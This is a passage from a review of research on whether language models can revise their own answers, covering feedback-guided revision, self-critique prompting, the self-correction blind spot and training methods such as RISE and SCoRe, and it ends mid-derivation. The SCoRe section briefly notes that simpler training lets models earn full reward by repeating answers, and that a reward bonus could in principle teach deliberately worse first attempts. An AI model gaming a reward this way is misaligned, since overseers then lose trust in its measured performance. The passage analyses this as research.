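Giving PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake, rather than a random one, raised the repair rate by 7 to 24 points, so knowing the location clearly helps. But the model was not much better at repairing its mistakes than at finding them, so the paper's title overstates the contrast. Even with the true location, the model left more than half of the wrong answers wrong on every type of puzzle. The rates of finding and repairing mistakes are not strictly comparable, though, because the model had only one chance to complete the solution after changing the faulty step. It might have repaired many more with several chances.

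Training also seems to help models locate mistakes. The researchers trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. On four of the five, it beat the large model prompted to name the faulty step directly, but it was still not accurate enough to be useful. In simulations, a mistake-finder had to be right about 60 to 70 per cent of the time for revision to fix more answers than it spoiled on most puzzles.

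### Telling a model what its answer must contain

An essay or a legal opinion may be weak because it leaves out something an examiner expects, and rarely because of a single faulty step. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested how well models revise such answers. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields. About a third are in mathematics, and others include essay questions from South Korean universities and law questions from the California bar exam.

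Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For an essay about several passages, one item is whether the response correctly identified the phenomenon in the first passage. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Experts with doctorates looked at 854 items and judged 96 per cent appropriate. GPT-4.1 marks each answer, which passes only if it satisfies every item. This standard is strict. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of satisfying each of ten items would pass only about 35 per cent of the problems.

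Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns, a first answer and four chances to revise it. In the unguided arm, the model received no feedback and could stop when it judged its answer good enough. In the guided arm, the feedback after each attempt identified the checklist items that the answer had failed. They also showed two models the whole checklist without marking the failed items. The table gives the percentage of problems that passed, and its last three columns show results at the fifth turn.

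| Model | First answer | No guidance | Whole checklist | Failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | – | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.1 | 5.8 | – | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Without guidance, no model's score changed by more than 2.6 points. With guidance, every model improved substantially, and eleven of the 34 passed more than 90 per cent of the problems. The abstract describes the guided results of proprietary and large open models as "near-perfect", which is fair for Claude Opus 4.1 but not for GPT-5 or the largest Llama. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers but finished well behind o3-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model that reached 98.2 per cent. Writing a good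 first answer and following detailed feedback therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The results with the whole checklist suggest a slightly different explanation, because about two thirds of the improvement in both models came from seeing the marking criteria. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the checklist alone added 44.5 points to the unguided score, and naming the failed items added another 18.9. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gains were 43.6 and 21.5.

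Suppose one checklist item is whether the answer discusses a landlord's duty to make repairs. A model given this item can write about that duty without examining its draft. As in the earlier experiment on writing from a list of concepts, comparing the revised answer with a first attempt that had the requirements in the prompt would show how much of the gain depends on revising.

When the models saw only half of the items, they usually satisfied those but still did poorly on the rest. The feedback did not seem to make them review the whole answer more carefully.

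Some unguided failures may also occur because models reason too little when they revise. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7 per cent less reasoning and mostly stopped correcting and verifying itself. In one example, it concluded by the third turn that its solution was complete and needed no substantive changes. When Lee and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer, its scores rose, but it still improved little from one turn to the next.

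### Repairing code from critiques

Code is a useful test because software can check whether a repair works. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studied models that write a program, run it on tests, explain why it failed, and rewrite it. The model may write the explanation itself, but the tests and error messages come from outside it.

Repair uses extra computation, so it should be compared with using the same amount of computation on new attempts. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times as high with ten programs and one repair of each as with 20 new programs. With two programs and ten repairs of each, its success rate was slightly lower than with 22 new programs. Varied first attempts mattered more than repeated repairs of the same few programs, probably because they were more likely to include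 one that was almost right.

Better critiques helped more. When GPT-4 wrote the critiques for GPT-3.5, the weaker model's repairs did better than both its usual self-repair and the same number of new attempts, at every budget. The researchers then recruited 16 people to critique 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, collecting two human critiques per program. GPT-4 also wrote two critiques of each program, then produced 25 repairs from each of the four critiques.

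| Problem difficulty | Repairs that pass with GPT-4's critique | Repairs that pass with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Overall | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human critiques. Poor diagnosis is therefore a plausible reason for many of the failed repairs. It can't be the only reason on competition problems, where about 85 per cent of repairs failed even with a human critique. Human critiques worked better than GPT-4's own, but the study didn't compare them with new attempts, so it doesn't show how much better they are than simply trying again.

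### When good feedback does not help

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used critiques that should have been much more accurate, because the critic could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The study tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended reasoning mode, on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and multiplication. Each model had up to ten attempts at a problem and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. It stopped as soon as it got the right answer, so accuracy could not fall from one attempt to the next.

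The researchers compared three kinds of feedback for the Llama models. The first was only a statement that the model's answer was wrong. The second was a critique the model itself had written while able to see the correct answer, and the third was a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, which could also see the correct answer. A filter removed the final answer from the critiques before the model read them.

The critiques from GPT-4.1 mini helped Llama-4-Maverick a great deal on hard questions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it scored 73.3 per cent, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 96.5 per cent, a gain of 10.6 points. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and progress then slowed sharply.

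Jiang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 per cent below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below on GPQA. The researchers also used OpenAI's o4-mini to sort the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved by cause of failure. In the four tasks reported, o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these failures to Claude not following sound feedback, which the researchers call "feedback resistance". Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of its labels in a sample.

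The GPQA results give the clearest evidence that models actually resist feedback, because the models only had to avoid answers already marked wrong, without finding a fault or writing a difficult solution. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even with no knowledge of the subject. Yet Llama-4-Maverick failed about 14 per cent of the questions after ten attempts when told only that its answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

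Some of the other failures have simpler explanations. If a model does not know a fact, a critique that leaves out the fact helps it little, so it is misleading to call the failure resistance. One multiplication task treated ordinary numbers as if they were in base 16, and no model scored above 20 per cent after ten attempts. The models seem to have lacked the skill, though GPT-4.1 mini also understood the rules poorly, which made some of its critiques unreliable.

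Sometimes the model may have had good reason to persist. One of the paper's examples of resistance is a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama-4-Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The critique was to look for an earlier crop, but it didn't name one, and the model answered wheat again. Historians commonly credit Borlaug's wheat with starting the Green Revolution, so the answer key is at least debatable.

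Jiang and colleagues also looked for causes:

- **Confidence.** Models that assigned a higher probability to their first answer were no less likely to correct it.
- **Familiarity.** The popularity of a topic, which they measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent relationship with how well a model took feedback on it.
- **Length of the problem.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps did not produce noticeably more resistance.
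- **Particular questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone cannot explain the failures.

These results make each explanation less likely, but Jiang and colleagues overstate them by claiming to have ruled the explanations out. They looked for correlations, mostly in a few models, and their measure of confidence, the average probability of the words in an answer, is only a rough one.

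Making the model's output more random with each attempt hardly reduced the problem, because the extra variety seldom led to the right answer. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but the models still stayed below their targets. This partial success suggests that repetition explains some of the failures but not all of them.

### When the feedback contains the answer

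If a critique gives the answer as 42 and the revision gives 42, the model has shown only that it can copy. If an experimenter means to reveal only the fault but also reveals the fix, a successful revision makes it seem that the model could fix the fault all along, so finding the fault looks more important than it is.

The studies differ in how well they prevent feedback from giving away the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' fullest feedback reveals the fix by design, so their weaker versions are especially informative. In *RefineBench*, a checklist item drafted from a reference answer can contain part of that answer. Olausson and colleagues found code or pseudocode in only 2 of the 80 human critiques, so GPT-4 was rarely copying a finished repair. But 23 of the 80 proposed a large change, such as treating a task as a minimum-cut problem instead of a shortest-path problem (two different kinds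 of network problem). Such a suggestion may give away the hardest part of the solution even if it contains no code.

The filter in *Feedback Friction* has a similar gap. It removes the final answer from the critique but leaves the steps leading to it, so if the critique describes the correct last calculation, the model only has to carry it out. The researchers also removed the intermediate results, but only for multiplication.

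The feedback in the PaLM 2 puzzle experiment revealed the least about the correction, because the model learned only where the mistake was and had to produce a different step. Repair rates were fairly modest, between 18 and 44 per cent. Other experiments with much higher rates used more capable models, but feedback that contained part of the fix probably also helped.

One useful control would be to give a model the original question and the critique but not its first attempt. If it did as well as when it could see that attempt, the critique would have worked as a hint, and the first attempt would have contributed little. Another would be to follow each revision with a new problem of the same kind and no feedback, to see whether the model had learned a method or only received an answer.

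### Finding the fault or fixing it

When capable models write open-ended answers, they usually have more trouble identifying what is missing than adding it. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can nearly always supply what an answer lacks once told what it is. Identifying what is missing often requires working out what the reader wants. Small models have trouble with both steps, as Llama-3.1-8B's result of 30 per cent with full guidance shows.

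In logic puzzles and introductory programming, models seem to have more trouble diagnosing errors than fixing them, though their fixes are far from reliable. Both steps are difficult on competition-level code and mathematics, where better critiques produce large gains but many problems remain unsolved even with good ones. When the model lacks a fact, the obstacle is the missing information, which a critique may deliberately withhold. In arithmetic under unfamiliar rules, the main difficulty seems to be carrying out the fix.

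These conclusions are based on models released between 2023 and early 2026. The gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemini-3-Flash suggests that more capable models find more mistakes without help, so newer models may gain less from feedback on problems like these. On harder problems, they may still need as much feedback.

Faults are also harder to find when more text surrounds them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini-3.1-Pro pairs of answers that differed only in a planted mistake, and it preferred the one without the mistake at least 96.6 per cent of the time. When it instead compared two full revisions by Gemini-3-Flash, only one of which had repaired the mistake, it chose the repaired answer 54.6 per cent of the time. Otherwise it preferred the other answer or called a tie, often because it favoured better style over a corrected error. The judge detected nearly all of these mistakes when nothing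 else differed, despite the paper's title claiming that models "can not detect" what users point out. It struggled to notice them among many other differences, so a critique that directs a model's attention can help even when it contains no new information.

A missing condition in a database command is easy to restore once someone points it out. But to explain properly why a program built on the wrong method fails, a critic may need to know which method would work. When GPT-4 cannot diagnose such a program, it may be missing the same idea it needed to write a correct one.

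## Experiments where the model has only its own critique

A model that criticises its own answer can only judge its finished draft and use more computation on the problem. It gets no outside information, such as test results, user complaints or marking criteria. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much this helps, partly because some early experiments gave the model outside information without making that clear.

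### One model drafts, criticises and revises

The best-known method uses one model and three prompts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) first asked a model for an answer, then showed it the answer and asked for feedback, then showed it both and asked for a better version. The last two steps were repeated up to four times, stopping early if the model's feedback called for no changes. Each prompt included a few worked examples, which led the model to give concrete feedback. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the feedback was that the loop was slow and should be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision used.

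The table gives the scores of the direct answer and the revised one.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
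| Covering a list of concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School maths | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The two dialogue figures add up to 100 for every model, so they are probably shares of head-to-head comparisons. If so, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply about three times out of four, which doesn't mean that its quality tripled. Madaan and colleagues also compared 150 pairs of replies themselves, without knowing which reply was the revision. They preferred the revision 48 per cent of the time and the original 20 per cent, and had no preference in the rest.

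These gains are still real, and they are largest where quality depends on taste or on meeting stated requirements. In the dialogue task, the feedback rated qualities such as how engaging and specific the reply was, so it gave the model the researchers' criteria as well as an assessment of its reply. In sentiment reversal, an extreme case, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero when it revised without any. The content of the feedback mattered much less when the task was to make code faster. There, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback and 24.8 without any.

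The method made almost no difference in school maths because the model rarely objected to its own work. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 per cent of the problems, although about 25 per cent of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections were to wrong answers, it missed at least three quarters of its mistakes.

Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from maths and code optimisation in which revision had failed. They attributed most of the failures to the feedback, which proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent of them and put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent. They attributed only 6 per cent to the reviser mishandling good feedback.

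### When the model does not know whether it was right

Other early studies had reported large gains from self-correction in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* traced these gains to the rule for deciding when to stop revising. The earlier researchers had checked each answer against the correct one and asked the model for a revision only if its answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this check. The table gives accuracy in percentages, with up to two rounds of revision under "Revised only if wrong".

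| Model | Task | First answer | Revised only if wrong | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Trivia needing several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
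| GPT-4 | Trivia needing several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

When an experiment uses the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, accuracy cannot fall, so even random guessing looks like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that picks an untried option at random each time it is told it was wrong would correct half of its mistakes within two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent, compared with the 89.7 per cent GPT-3.5 reached by revising its own answers.

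Without the labels, every model stayed level or got worse. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0 to 36.5 per cent on school maths after two rounds. The smaller drops are less certain, because the researchers tested most models on 200 questions per task (100 for trivia). GPT-4-Turbo's drop from 91.5 to 90.0 per cent in maths, for example, is a difference of three questions.

### Repaired answers minus spoiled ones

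A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,r - p\,s.$$

The invented judge from the section on measurement accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Suppose a model judges its own answers at these rates and revises those it rejects. If half of its attempts to fix a wrong answer succeed and half of its changes to a right answer ruin it, the model repairs 35 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of right ones. A model that starts with 40 right answers out of 100 repairs 21 and spoils 4, ending with 57. One that starts with 90 repairs 3.5 on average and spoils 9, ending with 84.5. With the same skill at judging and repairing, revision therefore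 raises a model's accuracy if it starts below about 78 per cent and lowers it if it starts above that.

Revision raises accuracy only if $r/s$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting accuracy, $r$ is the share of wrong answers the model repairs and $s$ is the share of right answers it spoils. GPT-4 began at 95.5 per cent on school maths, so its repair rate had to be more than 21 times its spoiling rate. Using the correct answers to decide when to stop sets $s$ to zero, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that preventing changes to right answers is the key to success.

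Revision also has to beat other uses of the same computation. One round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, for the answer, the critique and the revision. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues sampled three answers to each school maths problem and took the most common one, which raised accuracy from 76.7 to 82.5 per cent. They also compared voting with a related method, debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers and revise them. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0 per cent and voting reached 88.2. They did not run that test on a single model revising its own work, but since such revision lowered accuracy, voting would clearly have been better on these tasks.

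Their last objection concerns weak first prompts. The list-of-concepts task described earlier comes from *Self-Refine*, where revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1. The better prompt alone therefore outscored the original prompt with revision, using a seventh as many calls. The objection probably applies to some of the other tasks in *Self-Refine*, but showing that all the gains would vanish would require rerunning each task with a better first prompt.

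### Neutral prompts remove most of the harm

The model's answer also depends on how the researcher asks for a critique. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" as the place to find a snake in tall grass. When then prompted to "find problems" with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such leading prompts. Liu and colleagues instead asked the model to check whether its response was the most appropriate one and then answer the question again.

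They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so that the model's most probable token is always picked. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent probability to the verdict that its answer is right. At a temperature of one, it will reject the answer 30 per cent of the time, and at zero it never will. Liu and colleagues found that a higher temperature hurt GPT-3.5's revisions but hardly affected GPT-4's. They suggest that GPT-3.5 stated its verdict before its reasons, when it was less certain, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first. Temperature can't fully explain the earlier failures, though, because Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero.

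GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.9 to 66.3 per cent with the older, leading prompts. With neutral prompts it rose from 75.92 to 76.00 per cent, or one more correct answer out of 1,221. Averaged over all the tasks, the four main models gained between 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points.

A few gains were much larger, but they may have little to do with finding errors. Qwen2.5-14B improved by 14 points on school maths after revising, from 74.5 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 85.2 per cent before revising. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at school maths, so its first answers may have lost marks for formatting that revision then fixed.

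Another result from Liu and colleagues supports the view they were arguing against. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 per cent when it answered without explaining its reasoning, and 75.92 after it revised those answers by reasoning first. It also scored 75.92 when it explained its reasoning in the first attempt. They conclude that self-correction is about as effective as other ways of prompting a model. Their data support this, but it is a much weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. They did show convincingly that much of the damage in the earlier experiments came from the wording of the prompts.

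### Newer models, task by task

More recent models do gain from revising some kinds of answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models at a temperature of zero, without labels or tools. Their easiest task to check was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. The other tasks were hard reasoning puzzles from BBEH, expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and three word games. The table gives percentages before and after revision.

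| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
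| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |

(The last column combines two models: Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BBEH, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the other two tasks.)

The clearest success was on SAT, where revision removed at least 46 per cent of each model's errors and turned right answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1 per cent of the problems. A model can check a SAT answer by putting its values into the formula one clause at a time, which gives it a definite basis for keeping a right answer or changing a wrong one. Within BBEH, too, gains tended to be larger on the puzzles that two language models rated as easier to verify.

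Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam by revising its answers, but this isn't good evidence that it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It got 11 per cent of the questions right at first. Revision made 77 per cent of those right answers wrong and corrected only 12 per cent of the wrong ones. The score still rose because there were so many more wrong answers to correct. Guessing scores between 10 and 20 per cent on questions with five to ten options, so a model that starts in or below that range loses little by changing nearly all its answers.

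In games, a model that revises everything can do worse. In Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to help a partner guess certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Three of the other models improved slightly, and Gemini Pro improved more, from 1.89 to 2.07.

Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or with picking among several new attempts, so the objection about compute remains open for these models. On SAT, revision might well do better than either when first attempts are poor, because voting among wrong assignments helps little.

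### The same error in someone else's text

A model's failure to correct itself might mean that it cannot see the error, or that it doesn't look for one. To separate the two, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong text in two places. In one version, a user's message contains the question and a wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The shortfall, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

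$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from claiming that 1 + 1 is 3 to mistakes in long mathematical solutions. A model with a blind spot of that size that corrected 60 of 100 errors in a user's message would correct only about 21 in its own reply.

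Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, went from about 12 per cent correct to 87 per cent. These models were clearly able to fix most of the planted errors, but did not attempt to without the added word.

The finding is weaker evidence about revision than it first seems. Nobody asked the model to check its own reply, and in the simplest cases it just stopped after the wrong answer, whereas a user who states an answer is more or less asking whether it is right. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of starting a new turn. Every answer in the test was wrong, so $p$ in the arithmetic above was zero. A prompt that made a model doubt everything would therefore do very well, and the result can't show how many right answers "Wait" would turn wrong.

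Planted errors are also easier for a model to notice than its own. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had actually made and showed them to the same models as a user's text, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They could have caught at least that share of their own mistakes, and possibly more, since they may have left some of the user's errors uncorrected for reasons other than ignorance. But the share is far below 64.5 per cent, which suggests that presenting a model's answer as someone else's would fix few of its real mistakes.

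Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" to introduce a correction, presumably because people prefer examples without mistakes. Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between the two versions of the test. Shifting the activity during the model's own reply towards the pattern for a user's text made the models correct more errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the methods that improve self-correction do not explain why writing a token should make its error harder to detect.

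### Models that check their work before answering

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before their final answer, showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B got 84 per cent of the problems right, nearly the same as it got with the mode off and "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without long reasoning.

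Their training data probably explains much of this. The typical example contains 30 correction words in one large collection of text by reasoning models and 170 in another. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics. The model's accuracy on school maths problems with an error planted in its reply rose from under 3 per cent to 36 per cent, so the habit of checking it had learned carried over to another subject.

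Reasoning models already do some revision in their first attempt, so a separate second pass should add less. The evidence fits this but is indirect. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini Pro gained only 1.1 to 1.4 points on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. However, it started with far higher scores than the other models, so it had fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones that revision could spoil, which may also explain the small gains. In *RefineBench*, which included several reasoning models, unguided revision barely changed any model's score. A cleaner test would give one model the same revision prompts with its reasoning switched on and off.

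### Training a model to revise

Two methods from 2024 tried to train models to revise their own answers. Both need correct answers during training to score the model's attempts, but the trained model can revise without them.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, developed RISE, in which a model attempts a problem several times in a row and is prompted to reconsider after each attempt. For each attempt, the researchers find a better next answer, either by asking a more capable model or by sampling 16 answers from the model itself and keeping the best. They then fine-tune the model to write the better answer after its own earlier mistakes, giving correct answers more weight regardless of the earlier attempts.

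RISE worked well when a more capable model supplied the better answers. Mistral-7B got 35.3 per cent of school maths problems right at the first attempt and 59.2 per cent with a vote across five successive attempts, compared with 50.6 per cent with a vote among five separate first attempts. Because it comes from a vote, the 59.2 per cent doesn't measure the accuracy of the last revision alone. That model may have contributed knowledge as well as examples of revising, but ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2 on the more capable model's answers gave much smaller gains.

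The results are less impressive when the model supplies its own better answers. Training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.3 to 65.6 per cent on the first attempt and from 52.5 to 73.8 per cent after five attempts. Revision added 7.2 points before training and 8.2 afterwards, so nearly all the improvement was in the first attempt. Taking a vote among five separate first attempts gave 80.7 per cent. For Mistral-7B, the paper reports that revision added 6.6 points after this training, but the accuracies in its table differ by only 2.7 points.

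*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that addresses a problem with simpler training. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward for its second answer either by fixing a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Models tend to learn the second. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on pairs of wrong and right answers, plus some pairs of two right answers. It then scored 55.0 per cent on both attempts, and its second attempts no longer changed whether any answer was correct.

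SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer, and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements the method, sets $\alpha$ to 10. If we add up the rewards for both answers, a wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 11, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn nothing, and a right answer followed by a wrong one costs 9.

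The table shows results for competition maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash and short programs with Gemini 1.0 Pro, as percentages of all problems.

| Task and model | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Maths, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Code, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Code, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

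Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in maths by 15.6 points. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. In code, by contrast, the trained model repaired nearly twice as many programs as the original. SCoRe also partly answers the objection about compute, since voting over 32 answers per maths problem added 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers, each revised once, added 10.5.

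### Why the first attempt may not improve

In code, SCoRe raised the second-attempt score by about 8 points, while the first attempt solved only two fewer of the 164 problems than before. In maths, training only on first attempts raised the first-attempt score to 61.8 per cent, slightly above SCoRe's 60.0, but the score then fell by 2.4 points when the model revised its answers.

The two attempts use the same weights, but training can change one without the other because they answer different prompts. A model can learn to spot a faulty line in a finished program and still write that line when given only the problem. SCoRe's first stage deliberately keeps the first attempt from changing. SCoRe also gives a larger bonus when the model fixes a wrong answer than when both answers are right, which could in principle teach a model to do worse on its first attempt. The rise in first-attempt accuracy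 in maths suggests that this did not happen there.

A model that revises one set of drafts well can also fail to improve another. After Gemini 1.0 Pro was fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right programs, it repaired programs written by PaLM 2 almost as well as the SCoRe model did, scoring 59.8 per cent to SCoRe's 60.6. But when it revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1 to 54.3 per cent.

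Training a model to revise its answers sometimes improves its first attempt too, as it did for Llama-3-8B under RISE. The better answers in that training were complete solutions, so practice at writing them after a failed draft may have helped the model write them from scratch. Fine-tuning the model on revised answers, without the draft and the critique, is a more direct way to improve the first attempt.

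## Experiments that fine-tune a model on revised answers

In fine-tuning work from 2022 and 2023, researchers had a model revise drafts in response to critiques, then trained a model to write the revisions directly from the original prompts. This work led to the question of why a model needs a critique before it writes its better answer. The models are long obsolete, so their scores are now only of historical interest. The control conditions are still worth studying because they separate the effects of several things that a critique-and-revise method does at once.

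### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried the idea on 100 Reddit posts, with critiques they wrote themselves. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues scaled this method, imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), up to 5,000 posts with hired annotators. For each post, the larger study went through these steps:

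1. FeedME writes a short summary.
2. A person writes a critique of the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. FeedME reads the post, its summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
4. FeedME answers yes or no to the question of whether each revision incorporates the feedback. The revision with the highest probability of "yes", averaged over five wordings of the question, wins.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to write the winning revision from the post alone.

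About 77 per cent of the critiques were about coverage, usually something important that the summary had left out. Annotators took almost as long to write a critique (about 183 seconds) as to write an ideal summary (196 seconds).

### The argument for training on the best revision

Scheurer and colleagues justify the method with a derivation. Suppose a reward $R(x, y)$ measures how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. We would like the model to produce answers according to

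$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x, y)),$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours the best answers more strongly. Bringing the model $\pi$ close to this target means minimising

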